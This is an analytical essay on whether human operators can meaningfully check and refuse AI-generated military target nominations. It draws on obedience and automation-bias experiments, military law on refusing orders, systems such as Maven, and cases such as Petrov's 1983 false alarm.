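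In pilot sessions nobody disobeyed, because people thought refusing would spoil the study. The researchers therefore told participants that they were "not obliged to follow" the instructions and that the decision was theirs. Refusing an instruction on those terms is much milder than disobeying a commander.

Every cadet refused at least once, but cadets refused less often than civilians. In the two runs, 62% and 66% of cadets refused at least a tenth of the orders to shock, compared with 75% and 71% of civilians. Five civilians gave many shocks that the voice had told them not to give, and no cadet did. Greater discipline may explain both results. Money may also have played a part, because the cadets weren't allowed to earn extra pay in working hours and their payment went to a charity. This removed a selfish motive for unordered shocks and may have made ordered ones easier to justify.

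After the task, cadets rated their feelings and their reasons for refusing. Tricoche and colleagues correlated these ratings with how often cadets refused orders to give shocks. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation for felt responsibility was 0.29 in one run and 0.31 in the other, accounting for about 9% of the variation in refusals. The correlations were stronger for feeling bad about giving shocks (0.47 and 0.59) and for moral reasons (0.62 and 0.55).

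The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real relationship with how well they fit none. A value between a third and three is weak evidence either way. The Bayes factors for felt responsibility were 2.3 and 0.8, so the evidence that cadets who felt more responsible refused more is weak. The Bayes factors for feeling bad were over 100, which is strong evidence that feeling bad was related to refusing.

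The correlation with moral reasons is hard to interpret because some of it may come from the question's wording. Cadets rated how much they had disobeyed for moral reasons, and someone who hardly ever disobeyed can't sensibly answer "extremely".

The results for sense of agency seem to conflict. Participants, especially cadets, gave longer estimates when they disobeyed than when they obeyed, suggesting less agency, but the Bayes factors for these differences were inconclusive or favoured no effect. However, cadets who gave shorter estimates than other cadets refused more often (a correlation of −0.43, with a Bayes factor of 11.5). On a second version of the measure, which kept each person's overall level, the correlation shrank to −0.29 and the Bayes factor to 1.7. Tricoche and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which officer cadets and civilians had a similar sense of agency, so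 even the military difference found in 2020 may not be reliable.

As in Milgram's experiments, participants knew the person they were hurting had done nothing wrong, so they did not have to work out whether a shock was justified.

### Cadets advised by a machine

*Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) was a pilot study that used a task closer to an operator's job. In it, 31 Belgian cadets played drone operators looking at a radar grid of allied groups and, in two-thirds of the trials, one enemy. If they didn't attack the enemy, five allies would die. If they attacked, the enemy would die, but so might 10, 20 or 30 allies, depending on who was nearby. A group right beside the enemy had a 50% chance of being killed, and a group five cells away had 10%.

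Some trials had an enemy but no allies at risk, and some had no enemy. In the rest, the moral trials, participants had to choose between losses. If 20 allies each had a 20% chance of dying in an attack, attacking would kill four on average, while holding fire would lose five. With 30 allies at the same risk, attacking would kill six on average, so holding fire would be better.

Cadets did the task with three levels of help. At the lowest level, the display marked the area around the enemy where allies were at risk. The second added a scale showing how high the risk was, and the third added a yes-or-no recommendation that minimised expected allied losses. After each block of trials, cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 to 100. The average fell from 84 to 72 to 59 as the help increased.

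Their behaviour changed much less. They attacked in 54% of the moral trials, and the level of help had no statistically significant effect on how often they attacked, though there were too few cadets to rule out a modest effect. They chose the option with the lower expected loss slightly more often with a recommendation (95.8%) than with the risk scale alone (92.6%). The timing measure also showed no effect of machine help on agency. Salatino and colleagues note that earlier research, including a flight simulation, had found less agency with more automation, and that explicit judgements and time estimates may reflect different mental processes.

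A later study from the same research group, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), again had cadets play drone operators who weighed the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage. Each cadet completed one block without AI, one with an aggressive AI and one with a conservative AI. The AI's input influenced their decisions in trials that posed a moral conflict. Cadets reported feeling less responsible with either AI than without one, so the drop didn't depend on the AI being aggressive.

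The timing measure suggested more agency in the moral trials than in the others, but in the 2023 pilot it had suggested less. The tasks differed, but a measure that reverses between two such similar experiments is a poor basis for predicting what an operator will do. The ratings are more consistent, since in both studies cadets felt less responsible when a machine helped them.

Both tasks also limited the decision to two options, attacking or holding fire. Tossell and colleagues criticise earlier research on machines' moral influence for relying on short encounters and either-or dilemmas. An operator with real authority might have other options, such as asking for another look.

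### When feeling less responsible is accurate

A person with a good machine may feel less responsible because they really are contributing less, not because they are evading responsibility. In Douer and Meyer's rectangle-sorting experiment, students rated their own contribution after using each classifier, for instance by saying whether they had relied more on the classifier than on their own ability. The table compares those ratings with the share of responsibility the students would have had if they had used the classifier optimally, and the share they actually had by the researchers' formula.

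| Student's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy | Optimal share | Actual share | Felt contribution (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | High | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The students judged their influence fairly well, ranking the four combinations in the same order as their actual shares. But their ratings didn't show whether that influence helped. The weaker students felt they contributed least when they had the better classifier, yet they overruled it far more than they should have.

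The students' opinion of the classifier's quality explained more of their felt contribution than their actual influence on the result did. An operator who hears that the targeting software is excellent might therefore feel less responsible without relying on it any more than before. The students also thought that another person using the better classifier would be less responsible, so they weren't simply excusing themselves.

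These questions were about contribution to a sorting task, but a person can contribute little and still feel answerable for a death. In their paper on the formula, Douer and Meyer separate role responsibility, the duties a person must answer for, from the causal responsibility that the formula measures. They warn that an operator can become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame when a system fails despite having little control over it. An operator in that position who reports feeling only slightly responsible may be accurately describing how little control they had.

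### The moral buffer

The engineer Mary Cummings (2006) argued in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that the screens and recommendations through which people control weapons can act as a "moral buffer" that lets operators distance themselves ethically from their actions.

According to this argument, a screen makes the victim physically and emotionally remote. If the software acts without explanation, users start to treat it as an agent with its own intentions, and if it is usually right, they start to treat it as an authority. Responsibility then spreads across the team and the machine, much as people work less hard when others share a task. As a result, people may kill without thinking enough about the consequences.

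Cummings gives the example of APACHE, hospital software that estimates when further treatment is futile. Its designers meant doctors to consult it, but a busy doctor who has often seen it proved right might turn off life support and feel that the computer made the decision. Cummings also criticises a military planning tool that offered help through a cheerful cartoon dog, because this could make planning deaths feel like a game.

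Cummings based this argument on research on obedience, distance and computers, but didn't test it. The cadet experiments support the step about responsibility, since cadets felt less responsible when a machine helped them. They give much less support to the last step, because in the 2023 pilot felt responsibility fell by 25 points without a clear change in how often cadets attacked. The Israeli personnel were wary of strikes based on software, which is the opposite of what a moral buffer should produce.

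The experiments with commanders are a rough test of whether a layer between the decision and the victim makes people crueller. In the first experiment, participants chose more shocks as commanders (31.6 out of 60) than when they pressed the key themselves (29.2). In the second, they chose fewer as commanders (31.3, compared with 36.3). Caspar and colleagues also found in the first experiment that people whose sense of agency dropped more when they commanded didn't order more extra shocks. The layer was another person rather than a machine, though, and commanders could still see the victim.

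Experiments about money provide better support. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who involved an AI in dividing money with someone else gave that person significantly less. Those who thought the AI bore more responsibility were also more likely to involve it. PsyPost's *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI* describes research in which 12% to 16% of people stayed honest when they could hand a task to an AI by setting it a vague goal, compared with about half when they used supervised learning, which trains the AI on examples.

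These people profited from behaving badly, and many may have used the AI because it gave them cover. They also handed over the task beforehand. An operator gains nothing so direct from a wrongful strike, and an operator in the loop reviews what the machine proposes. The closest military equivalent is a person who sets limits and launches a weapon that nobody can recall. That person can also give a broad goal, such as attacking any radar in an area, without having to picture who is standing next to the radar. The moral buffer may therefore be a bigger problem before launch than during the review of a single target, although no experiment has compared the two.

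### Making people answer for their decisions

If machines make people feel less responsible, requiring people to justify their decisions might help. Psychologists began testing this in the 1990s with simulated flying, after finding that people made serious errors with automated aids. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a test in which students tracked a moving target and watched several gauges. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong and the gauges were always right.

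Six times during the session, the aid gave an instruction that the other displays contradicted. Students followed these instructions 3.9 times on average, and only one student never did. On six other occasions, the aid failed to announce an event. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of these events, compared with 0.2 for students who had no aid and watched the gauges themselves. Students with the aid underestimated its accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time.

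In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which participants had to justify how they worked and how accurate their results were. According to Cummings, this accountability reduced errors of omission and commission and improved overall performance. That suggests people made errors partly because they weren't checking, and that they could check when they had a reason to.

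Professional pilots responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put them through simulated flights with similar traps and found that making them accountable had no significant effect. However, pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, a 1996 conference abstract, reports the same pattern among students and commercial pilots, but it appears to come from the same research programme, so it may not be independent support.

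Airline pilots answer for their passengers' lives every day, so they may already have felt fully accountable, and an experimenter's request to explain themselves probably added little. If so, external accountability helps people who lack a strong professional standard of their own, and experienced operators might respond more like pilots than students. The pilots who felt accountable may also have simply been more careful, since the researchers compared them after the experiment and hadn't assigned anyone to feel accountable.

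*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, a later experiment, had 52 undergraduates identify friends and enemies in a military task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among participants whom the researchers had made accountable. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because each of the four groups had only about 13 people, if the groups were equal in size. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, notes that there is little research on accountability when people work with automation, and doubts that findings about people dealing with other people simply carry over. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability, the task and the interface among the factors that seem to affect how strong automation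 bias is and how long it lasts.

People can be held accountable for how they decide or for the outcome. Earlier research suggested that accountability for outcomes tends to harm judgement. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* by randomly assigning more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Accountable forecasters did better than the others, and holding them accountable for being right improved their accuracy further.

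Militaries would find it hard to copy this because operators, unlike forecasters, often don't find out whether they were right. If operators have to explain every rejection but no approvals, accountability is likely to reduce overrides.

### Does feeling responsible lead people to override?

The correlation among the Belgian cadets has at least three possible explanations. Feeling responsible may have led cadets to refuse. Refusing may have made them feel responsible, because they had made their own choice instead of following the order. Or cadets who cared more about the victim may have both refused more and felt more responsible. The researchers asked about feelings only after the task, so the timing doesn't help distinguish these explanations. Milgram's results have the same limitation, since he too asked about responsibility only afterwards.

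The third explanation could easily account for a correlation of 0.3. The standard way to check is to calculate a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two things are related among people who are alike in a third. In one of the runs, refusal had a correlation of 0.29 with felt responsibility and 0.47 with feeling bad about giving shocks. Suppose, as an invented figure, that felt responsibility and feeling bad had a correlation of 0.5 with each other. The partial correlation between refusal and felt responsibility would then be

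(0.29 − 0.47 × 0.5) / √((1 − 0.47²) × (1 − 0.5²)) ≈ 0.07.

The link would almost disappear. If the invented figure were 0.2, the result would be about 0.23, and most of the link would remain. Even a result near zero wouldn't prove that responsibility is irrelevant. People may feel guilty about a shock because they feel responsible for it, in which case adjusting for guilt removes part of the effect the calculation is meant to measure.

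Experiments that change how responsible people feel are more informative, but they have limits too. In the shock experiments, orders cut felt responsibility by more than half, but participants were supposed to obey them, so their behaviour couldn't show whether feeling less responsible changed what they did. In the 2023 pilot, machine help reduced cadets' felt responsibility but barely altered their choices. This is evidence against a large effect, although the machine's recommendations were sensible, so a cadet who felt responsible had good reason to follow them. In the flight simulations, accountability made students check their instruments more, but they may have done so because they feared looking careless, and none of them had to decide whether to harm a person.

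This evidence suggests that making people answer for their accuracy can get them to look harder, at least if they are students, and an operator who looks harder is more likely to notice the spade. There is much less evidence that feeling responsible makes an operator act on a doubt they already have. Moral concern for the person who would be harmed may be more likely to do that, because guilt was more strongly linked to refusal, but that evidence is also only correlational.

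What operators feel responsible for may matter as much as how responsible they feel. In the 2023 drone task, cadets who held fire let five allies die, so a cadet who felt strongly responsible had reasons both to attack and to hold back.

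## Orders, law and pace: what it takes to refuse

An operator who sees a spade and cares what happens to the man still has to reject the software's mark in front of other people. Doing so can mean contradicting a commander who wants the strike, breaking a procedure that requires staff to approve marks above a certain confidence, or missing a target quota. The targeting experiments with cadets and other personnel included none of these pressures.

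### One nomination and the people who handle it

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military, is a well-documented example of software that handles targets from detection to attack. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that computer-vision models label possible targets in live drone or satellite video and put yellow boxes around them. A user can then select a target, compare the weapons within reach and order the strike, all in the same program. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the system to pass targets from intelligence analysts to decision-makers to firing units, and then back to analysts who examined the damage.

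In a full chain of this kind, an analyst would check the label given to the man on the farm track and keep or discard it. Targeting staff would compare his location with the no-strike list and estimate how many civilians the attack might kill. A legal adviser would tell the commander whether the attack seemed lawful. The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, would accept the risk to civilians and give the order, and a crew would fire. The operator in the example could hold more than one of these jobs.

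| Person | Power to stop the strike | Reasons they must give | Main risk in objecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Can discard the label, though someone may nominate the man again | To a supervisor, if discards look too frequent | A reputation for being slow or timid |
| Legal adviser | Can only advise against it | Legal grounds, to the commander | Losing the commander's ear |
| Commander | Can refuse or postpone | To superiors, for a missed target or dead civilians | Blame if the man was a fighter and later kills someone |
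| Shooter | Can hold fire or abort | To the commander, at once | Punishment for disobeying an order |

The details vary between forces, and the last two columns are partly guesswork about how such chains work. The legal adviser's position is clearer. The adviser counsels the commander, who makes the decision. *The human element in decisions about the use of force* quotes the treaty rule behind this position, Article 82 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to have legal advisers available "to advise military commanders".

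Wes Bryant, who controlled hundreds of strikes for the US Air Force, believes everyone involved has the power to object. "Anyone can stand up, anyone can raise a hand," he says in *UN report says drug boat strikes are war crimes* (Campbell, 2026). But an Air Force veteran quoted in the same article points out that a door gunner may know hardly anything about the operation. The shooter, who has the last chance to stop the strike, therefore often has the least information for deciding whether to do so.

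Several people in the chain can approve a strike without anyone checking the spade again. The legal adviser may take the identification as given and consider only whether killing a fighter so close to a house would be lawful. The commander then sees that an analyst has validated the target and a lawyer has cleared it. Both endorsements depend on the analyst's look at one label, so they are not independent, though they appear to be.

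The time available ranges from weeks to seconds. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) describes deliberate targeting as planning an attack days or weeks ahead, and dynamic targeting as dealing with targets that emerge during operations. Commanders can delegate many of these decisions, but only ministers and senior officials can approve attacks on some very sensitive targets. Even a careful review can be fairly quick. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes exercises in which the corps showed it could complete its approval process for sensitive targets within two hours, though that is still too slow when the man on the track will be indoors in twenty seconds.

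Automation can also shorten the chain of people involved in a strike. Palantir representatives told Janes, a defence publisher, in May 2026 that parts of the company's software could be automated to the point where one person approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier gave that approval by phone or tablet. An operator in that position has fewer people to defy, but nobody later in the chain will catch a mistake the operator misses.

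### Why the duty to refuse rarely covers a doubtful target

Soldiers have a duty to refuse some orders. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, someone who commits a crime under orders can escape responsibility only if they were legally obliged to obey, they did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. The article removes an excuse and does not command anyone to refuse, but a soldier who wants to avoid prosecution has to refuse.

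The United States is not a party to the Statute, but its military law is similar. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice makes it an offence to disobey a lawful order. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, "I was following orders" is no defence if the soldier knew the order was unlawful, or if a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Shulkitas (2026), in *The Discipline of Refusal*, links this test to the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the conviction of Lieutenant William Calley. The manual also allows courts to infer that an order to carry out a military duty is lawful, so soldiers who disobey bear the risk of being wrong.

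This test suits an order to shoot prisoners, but not the farm track, where an order to strike a fighter with a rifle would be lawful on its face and the operator disputes a fact. In the earlier example, where 90% of nominations are lawful and the operator judges 80% of them correctly, the target is still 69% likely to be lawful after the operator objects. A person of ordinary sense could not claim to know that the strike was unlawful. Yet if a wrongful killing is five times as bad as a missed target, the operator should stop the strike. It takes far less certainty that a strike is unlawful to make stopping it the better choice than to make obeying a crime, and most of an operator's real doubts probably fall between those two thresholds.

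Criminal law has the same gap after a strike. The Rome Statute's war crime of attacking civilians requires intent to attack them, so a crew that honestly mistakes a farmer for a fighter has not committed it.

A recommendation from software is not an order, so operators who reject one disobey nobody and in principle need no special right to do so. In practice, commanders can give recommendations the force of orders by telling staff to approve everything above a certain score. A recommendation also becomes an order for the crew when a commander accepts it and orders the strike.

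The rules on precautions in attack fit an operator's doubt much better. Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, the force must cancel or suspend the attack, and if it doubts whether a person is a civilian, it must treat them as one. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but under the July 2023 edition of the Pentagon's law of war manual, commanders are to presume that people are protected from attack unless the available information indicates otherwise. An operator can rely on these rules without accusing anyone of ordering a crime. An operator who says "I can't verify the rifle" is telling the commander that the unit hasn't finished a step the law requires, which is probably much easier to say to a colonel than "I refuse".

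The lawfulness of an order can be disputed. Campbell reports that US strikes on boats allegedly carrying drugs had killed 223 people by September 2026. A UN expert, Ben Saul, found reasonable grounds to believe the strikes were murders under international law, while the Trump administration says they are lawful. Troops who refuse an order that their own military considers lawful can face immediate punishment and lose their careers, even if an outside expert disagrees.

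### What US troops say they would refuse

In June 2025 the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty US troops about unlawful orders (Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso, *When US troops refuse illegal commands*, Asia Times, 2025). Only 9% said they would "obey any order", 9% didn't know and 2% had no comment. UMass Amherst (2025) describes the other 80% as understanding their duty to uphold the constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even when ordered to violate them.

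When troops described unlawful orders in their own words, about a quarter wrote about a duty to disobey orders that were obviously wrong, criminal or unconstitutional. The most common example was harming civilians, which 26% gave without prompting.

Far fewer, between a third and a half, said they would disobey a specific order to torture prisoners, use a nuclear bomb against a city, or kill civilians by shooting or starving them. Among troops who answered the question about the bomb first, 69% said they would obey, compared with 56% of those who first had to write about the duty to disobey. If each group made up roughly half the sample, that 13-point gap is too large to put down to chance. Reminding troops that shooting civilians violates international law raised their willingness to disobey by eight points.

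A reminder might therefore help operators too, and it would take almost no time or money. But most of those who had just written about the duty to disobey still said they would bomb the city. The scenarios also described blatant crimes. The lab has published no results on targets that are probably lawful, where a reminder might have no effect because troops wouldn't think the duty to refuse applied.

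All these figures are statements of intention. Whether troops would really disobey is "a murkier question", Carpenter says in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*. Milgram found a large gap between what people predicted and what volunteers did. When he described his shock experiment to 110 people who had not taken part, all of them predicted that they would stop before the end, but most volunteers in the best-known version continued to the end. Surveys could also understate disobedience, since soldiers may hesitate to tell a researcher that they would disobey. Some of the troops in the 2025 survey imagined avoiding an order without openly refusing it, by asking questions, creating diversions or "becoming violently ill". An operator might claim a fault in the video link, which a record of overrides would not show as an objection.

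Attitudes can also change quickly. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority* describes the same lab's survey of military-trained Americans during a bombing campaign against Iran. The share who thought the president should have sole authority over nuclear weapons fell by ten points during the crisis. The survey was about who should have the power to give an order, not about refusing one, but it suggests that peacetime answers may be a poor guide to wartime.

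### Four seconds or fifteen

Operators who would refuse if they had time to think may not get that time. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this time pressure. The study, from the Belgian group behind the cadet drone experiments, had 36 cadets and officers play drone pilots who could attack a group of enemies or hold fire. Attacking was clearly right in some trials and clearly wrong in others. In the moral trials, attacking would kill enemies but might also harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding fire could lead to allied deaths. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without a recommendation from an AI, which appeared after they had looked at the details.

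The researchers report no effect of the AI or the time limit on how often participants attacked, although they had expected people in a hurry to rely on the AI and change their decisions. Participants attacked in 96% of the clear attack trials, 60% of the moral trials and 2% of the trials where they should have held fire. They felt slightly less responsible with the AI and under time pressure. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average was 75 without the AI and 69 with it, and 73 with a 15-second limit and 71 with a 4-second limit. The drop under time pressure was a little larger in the moral trials.

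Salatino and colleagues take the lower responsibility as support for the idea that time pressure may lead to over-reliance, but their results don't show over-reliance, and the attack rate can't rule it out. If the AI recommended attacking in some moral trials and holding fire in others, participants could have followed it every time without changing their overall rate. To measure compliance, the researchers would have needed to count how often participants accepted bad advice, and the paper doesn't report how often the advice was bad.

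Civilian experiments that did include bad advice give more reason for concern. Salatino and colleagues cite one in which people managing uncrewed vehicles noticed fewer of the automation's mistakes with 12 seconds to decide than with 25. In another, people screening luggage X-rays did worse with 4.5 seconds than with 9. Those with an automated aid accepted many of its wrong recommendations, but the shorter limit also hurt people working without one, so trust in the machine was not the only problem.

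Running out of time also had no particular consequence in the drone experiment, where the next trial began, but for an operator on the loop it means the weapon fires.

### Approval without bias

An operator can approve nearly everything without trusting the software too much. In a hypothetical case, a reviewer receives 60 nominations an hour and needs five minutes to check each one properly, so there is time to check only 12. If the standing procedure is to approve any target unless there is a specific reason not to, the other 48 are approved unexamined. If 90% of nominations are lawful, about five of those 48 are wrong. Even if the reviewer knew the software's exact error rate and caught most of the errors among the 12, about five people would still die by mistake every hour. Training against automation bias would not prevent those deaths. Holding every unchecked target instead would save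 those five people but give up about 43 valid targets an hour, so a commander under pressure has an obvious reason not to adopt that procedure.

Quotas can similarly limit refusals. In the earlier example, the operator objected to 26 of 100 nominations. If the unit has to deliver 80 approved targets from those 100, the operator can act on only 20 of the objections, and at least six strikes go ahead against the operator's judgement. Paperwork can have the same effect. If approving takes one click and rejecting requires an explanation that takes three minutes to write, the 26 objections take 78 minutes to write up while the queue grows.

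Some military leaders have ambitions on this scale. Tollast and colleagues mention a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day, which is one every 29 seconds around the clock. Probasco reports that US Army leaders hope firing units will be able to make 1,000 good decisions an hour. The American goal, however, counts both choosing and dismissing a target as decisions. An operator working towards it can reject the man with the spade without falling behind, but a rejection adds nothing to the general's 3,000. A unit's measure of output may therefore matter as much as its pace.

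Faster software can still leave time for thought. Drew Cukor, the Marine officer who first led the programme behind Maven, says in the CSIS article that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analysing it. If software does the collecting, they could examine each target for longer and still finish sooner. CSIS argues that Maven speeds up decisions without lowering their quality, but that depends on how the military uses the time it saves. In exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a celebrated Iraq war targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000, so much of the saving evidently went into reducing staff.

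At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that an approval button on its own does not demonstrate control. She argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The arithmetic supports her point about time, at least for units whose procedure is to approve what they can't check.

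### Who should answer for the strike

If pace and procedure largely determine what operators approve, it seems unfair to hold them responsible for the result. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for operators in this position. She argues that blaming them protects the technology and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both cases, much of the blame fell on operators whose control systems had given them confusing information.

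One objection is that militaries often punish nobody. After a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Pentagon disciplined no one. Elish's defenders could answer that operators can be blamed by their unit, or blame themselves, without formal punishment. Another objection is that the term could excuse operators who deserve blame. An operator who had a clear view of the spade, a minute to spare and a working stop button did have control, so Elish's argument applies much less to them than to the reviewer with 60 nominations an hour.

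Fear of becoming a crumple zone could make operators more or less likely to comply. If their superiors investigate every wrongful strike but never a missed target, operators are safer rejecting anything doubtful. But an operator who overrides the software and lets a fighter escape has only their own judgement to point to, while one who follows it and kills a farmer can at least point to the software. In a unit that worries mostly about missed targets, fear of blame will probably make operators more compliant.

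Some lawyers and military scholars would put responsibility earlier, with the people who decide where, when and against what to use a weapon. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) cites Merel Ekelhof, who argues that focusing on how people interact with a weapon during its deployment overlooks how militaries really work, and Eric Talbot Jensen, who argues that the law of war doesn't require direct human control over weapons. Gunners are still considered responsible for an artillery shell, even though they can't recall it. Planners also have lawyers, maps and time to argue, which an operator with twenty seconds lacks. An officer who thinks a search area is too large can say so at a meeting, without having to stop an attack already under way.

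The obvious objection to advance control is that planners can't foresee the spade. Its defenders can reply that planners should then forbid the weapon to attack people carrying long objects near farmland, and use it only where such mistakes hardly ever arise, for instance against radars at sea. That is a good answer, but it rules out most of the targets for which militaries want faster software. Tollast and colleagues note that one stated aim of Britain's planned Digital Targeting Web is more dynamic targeting, which means striking things nobody had located in advance. Limits set before launch can be enough to keep people responsible for a weapon with a narrow task, but not for one that a military bought to respond to surprises.

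Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the law better than people do. They point out that the law of war permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never requires it. They retell George Orwell's story from the Spanish Civil War of seeing an enemy soldier run along a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers. The man was a lawful target, but Orwell didn't feel like shooting him. A machine programmed to obey the law would have fired. An army of such machines might always use all the force the law allows against every lawful target. Shany and Shereshevsky think this conflicts with the humanitarian spirit of the law, which treats killing in war as a regrettable compromise.

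Others have pointed out that soldiers also feel anger and cruelty, which lead them to kill people they should spare. Shany and Shereshevsky reply that they care about choice rather than kindness. As long as a person might decline to fire, for whatever reason, neither side has to regard the outcome as fixed. They concede that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh the value of this choice, and that their argument would weaken if engineers built machines that sometimes held their fire.

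International law may leave soldiers free to spare a lawful target, but their own military's law generally doesn't once a superior has ordered the attack. Orwell decided alone whether to shoot the man holding up his trousers. An American crew member who received a direct order to fire at the same man, and refused out of pity, could face a court martial. The freedom that Shany and Shereshevsky value therefore belongs mainly to commanders and to operators whose commanders leave them some discretion. Even then, it matters little if the operator receives 60 nominations an hour and approves them all. Their argument therefore supports protecting operators' discretion as well as keeping human operators.

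### Making it easier to object

Militaries could support dissent in several ways, but almost all the evidence about whether these work comes from other fields.

The simplest way to make refusal easier is to promise that nobody will be punished for aborting a strike in good faith. *When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk* (Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues, 2026) argues that even senior leaders need to be able to challenge questionable orders without fearing retaliation. Many airlines similarly tell pilots to abandon a landing if the approach becomes unstable, and promise not to punish them for it. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2017 that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable approaches, even though their own lives are at stake. A no-penalty rule for operators is surely worth having, but the airlines' experience suggests it won't change much on its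 own.

A second person could review the target without seeing the first person's decision. In the example with 90% lawful nominations, one reviewer who is right 80% of the time lets through 2 of the 10 unlawful targets and stops 18 valid ones. If a second, equally accurate and fully independent reviewer can also stop the strike, only 0.4 unlawful targets get through on average, but the unit loses about 32 valid ones. The second review loses nine valid targets for each wrongful killing it prevents, so it is worthwhile only if a wrongful killing is more than nine times as bad as a missed target. Many breast-screening programmes in Europe have two radiologists read each scan, which tends to catch somewhat more cancers. Two operators watching the same video would make many of the same errors, so adding the second would help less.

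Seeing a colleague refuse can also make refusal easier. In one version of Milgram's experiment, two actors posing as fellow "teachers" refused to go on, and only 4 of the 40 volunteers then continued to the end. Carpenter and Santoso cite research by the criminologist Eva Whitehead on real cases of disobedience, which found that when some troops refuse, others find the courage more easily.

Commanders could also log overrides. Shulkitas proposes that officers with constitutional concerns about a lawful order put them in writing and copy an inspector general, while the commander keeps the power to go ahead. The proposal isn't about targeting, but operators could use a quicker version, such as a button that records "identification doubtful" even when the strike proceeds. Investigators could then tell compliance from deference, which they can't do from an ordinary approval record. In experiments,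 having to justify their accuracy led students to check automation more carefully but had no significant effect on professional pilots. If a unit logs only rejections, the log adds to the burden of objecting, so approvals should take the same effort to record.

Finally, supervisors could plant false targets among the real ones, with a technical block on firing at them. Airport security services do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, which tests screeners and gives them immediate feedback. Operators rarely get feedback when they approve a wrong target, so planted errors might be their only regular chance to learn from one. An operator who rejects 24 of 40 false targets has a detection rate of 60%, give or take about 15 points. Supervisors would have to plant valid targets too, because an operator who rejects everything would score 100%. The false targets would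 also have to resemble mistakes the software really makes, such as marking a spade as a rifle during planting season.

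## What operators did in real conflicts and accidents

The best-documented cases of people responding to bad warnings in a crisis or a war are a Soviet missile alarm in 1983, two kinds of air defence accident, Israel's bombing of Gaza and the US campaign against Iran. They are less clear-cut than the experiments, which planted false targets. In some of them nobody is known to have doubted the target, and in one the people were wrong even though the machine's data were right.

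| Case | What the machine reported | What people judged | Who could have stopped it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet alarm, 1983 | Five US nuclear missiles | A false alarm | The duty officer, then his superiors | No Soviet response |
| USS *Vincennes*, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | A diving Iranian fighter | The captain | 290 people killed |
| Patriot batteries, 2003 | Missiles, which were really friendly jets | Missiles | Battery crews and their headquarters | Three aircrew killed |
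| Lavender in Gaza, from 2023 | Suspected militants | In some officers' accounts, only that the target was male | Intelligence officers and commanders | Unknown number of wrong targets |
| Minab, Iran, 2026 | A military site, reportedly with warnings that the data were old | A valid target | Whoever approved the target | More than 150 people killed |

### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow on 26 September 1983 when a satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. It soon reported four more. Petrov's job was to assess the alarm and report to his superiors. He controlled no weapons, and Soviet leaders would have decided whether to retaliate. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. The system had misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile launches.

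Petrov later said he had expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles rather than five. He also knew that the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. But he told the BBC in 2013 that he had never been sure the alarm was false, and put the odds at about even.

Petrov may have put too much trust in the alarm. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night was one in 100,000, and the system raised a false alarm one night in 1,000. Even if the system never missed an attack, only about 1% of its alarms would be real. Someone in Petrov's position could therefore reasonably disbelieve an alarm without any evidence beyond what the sensors had detected.

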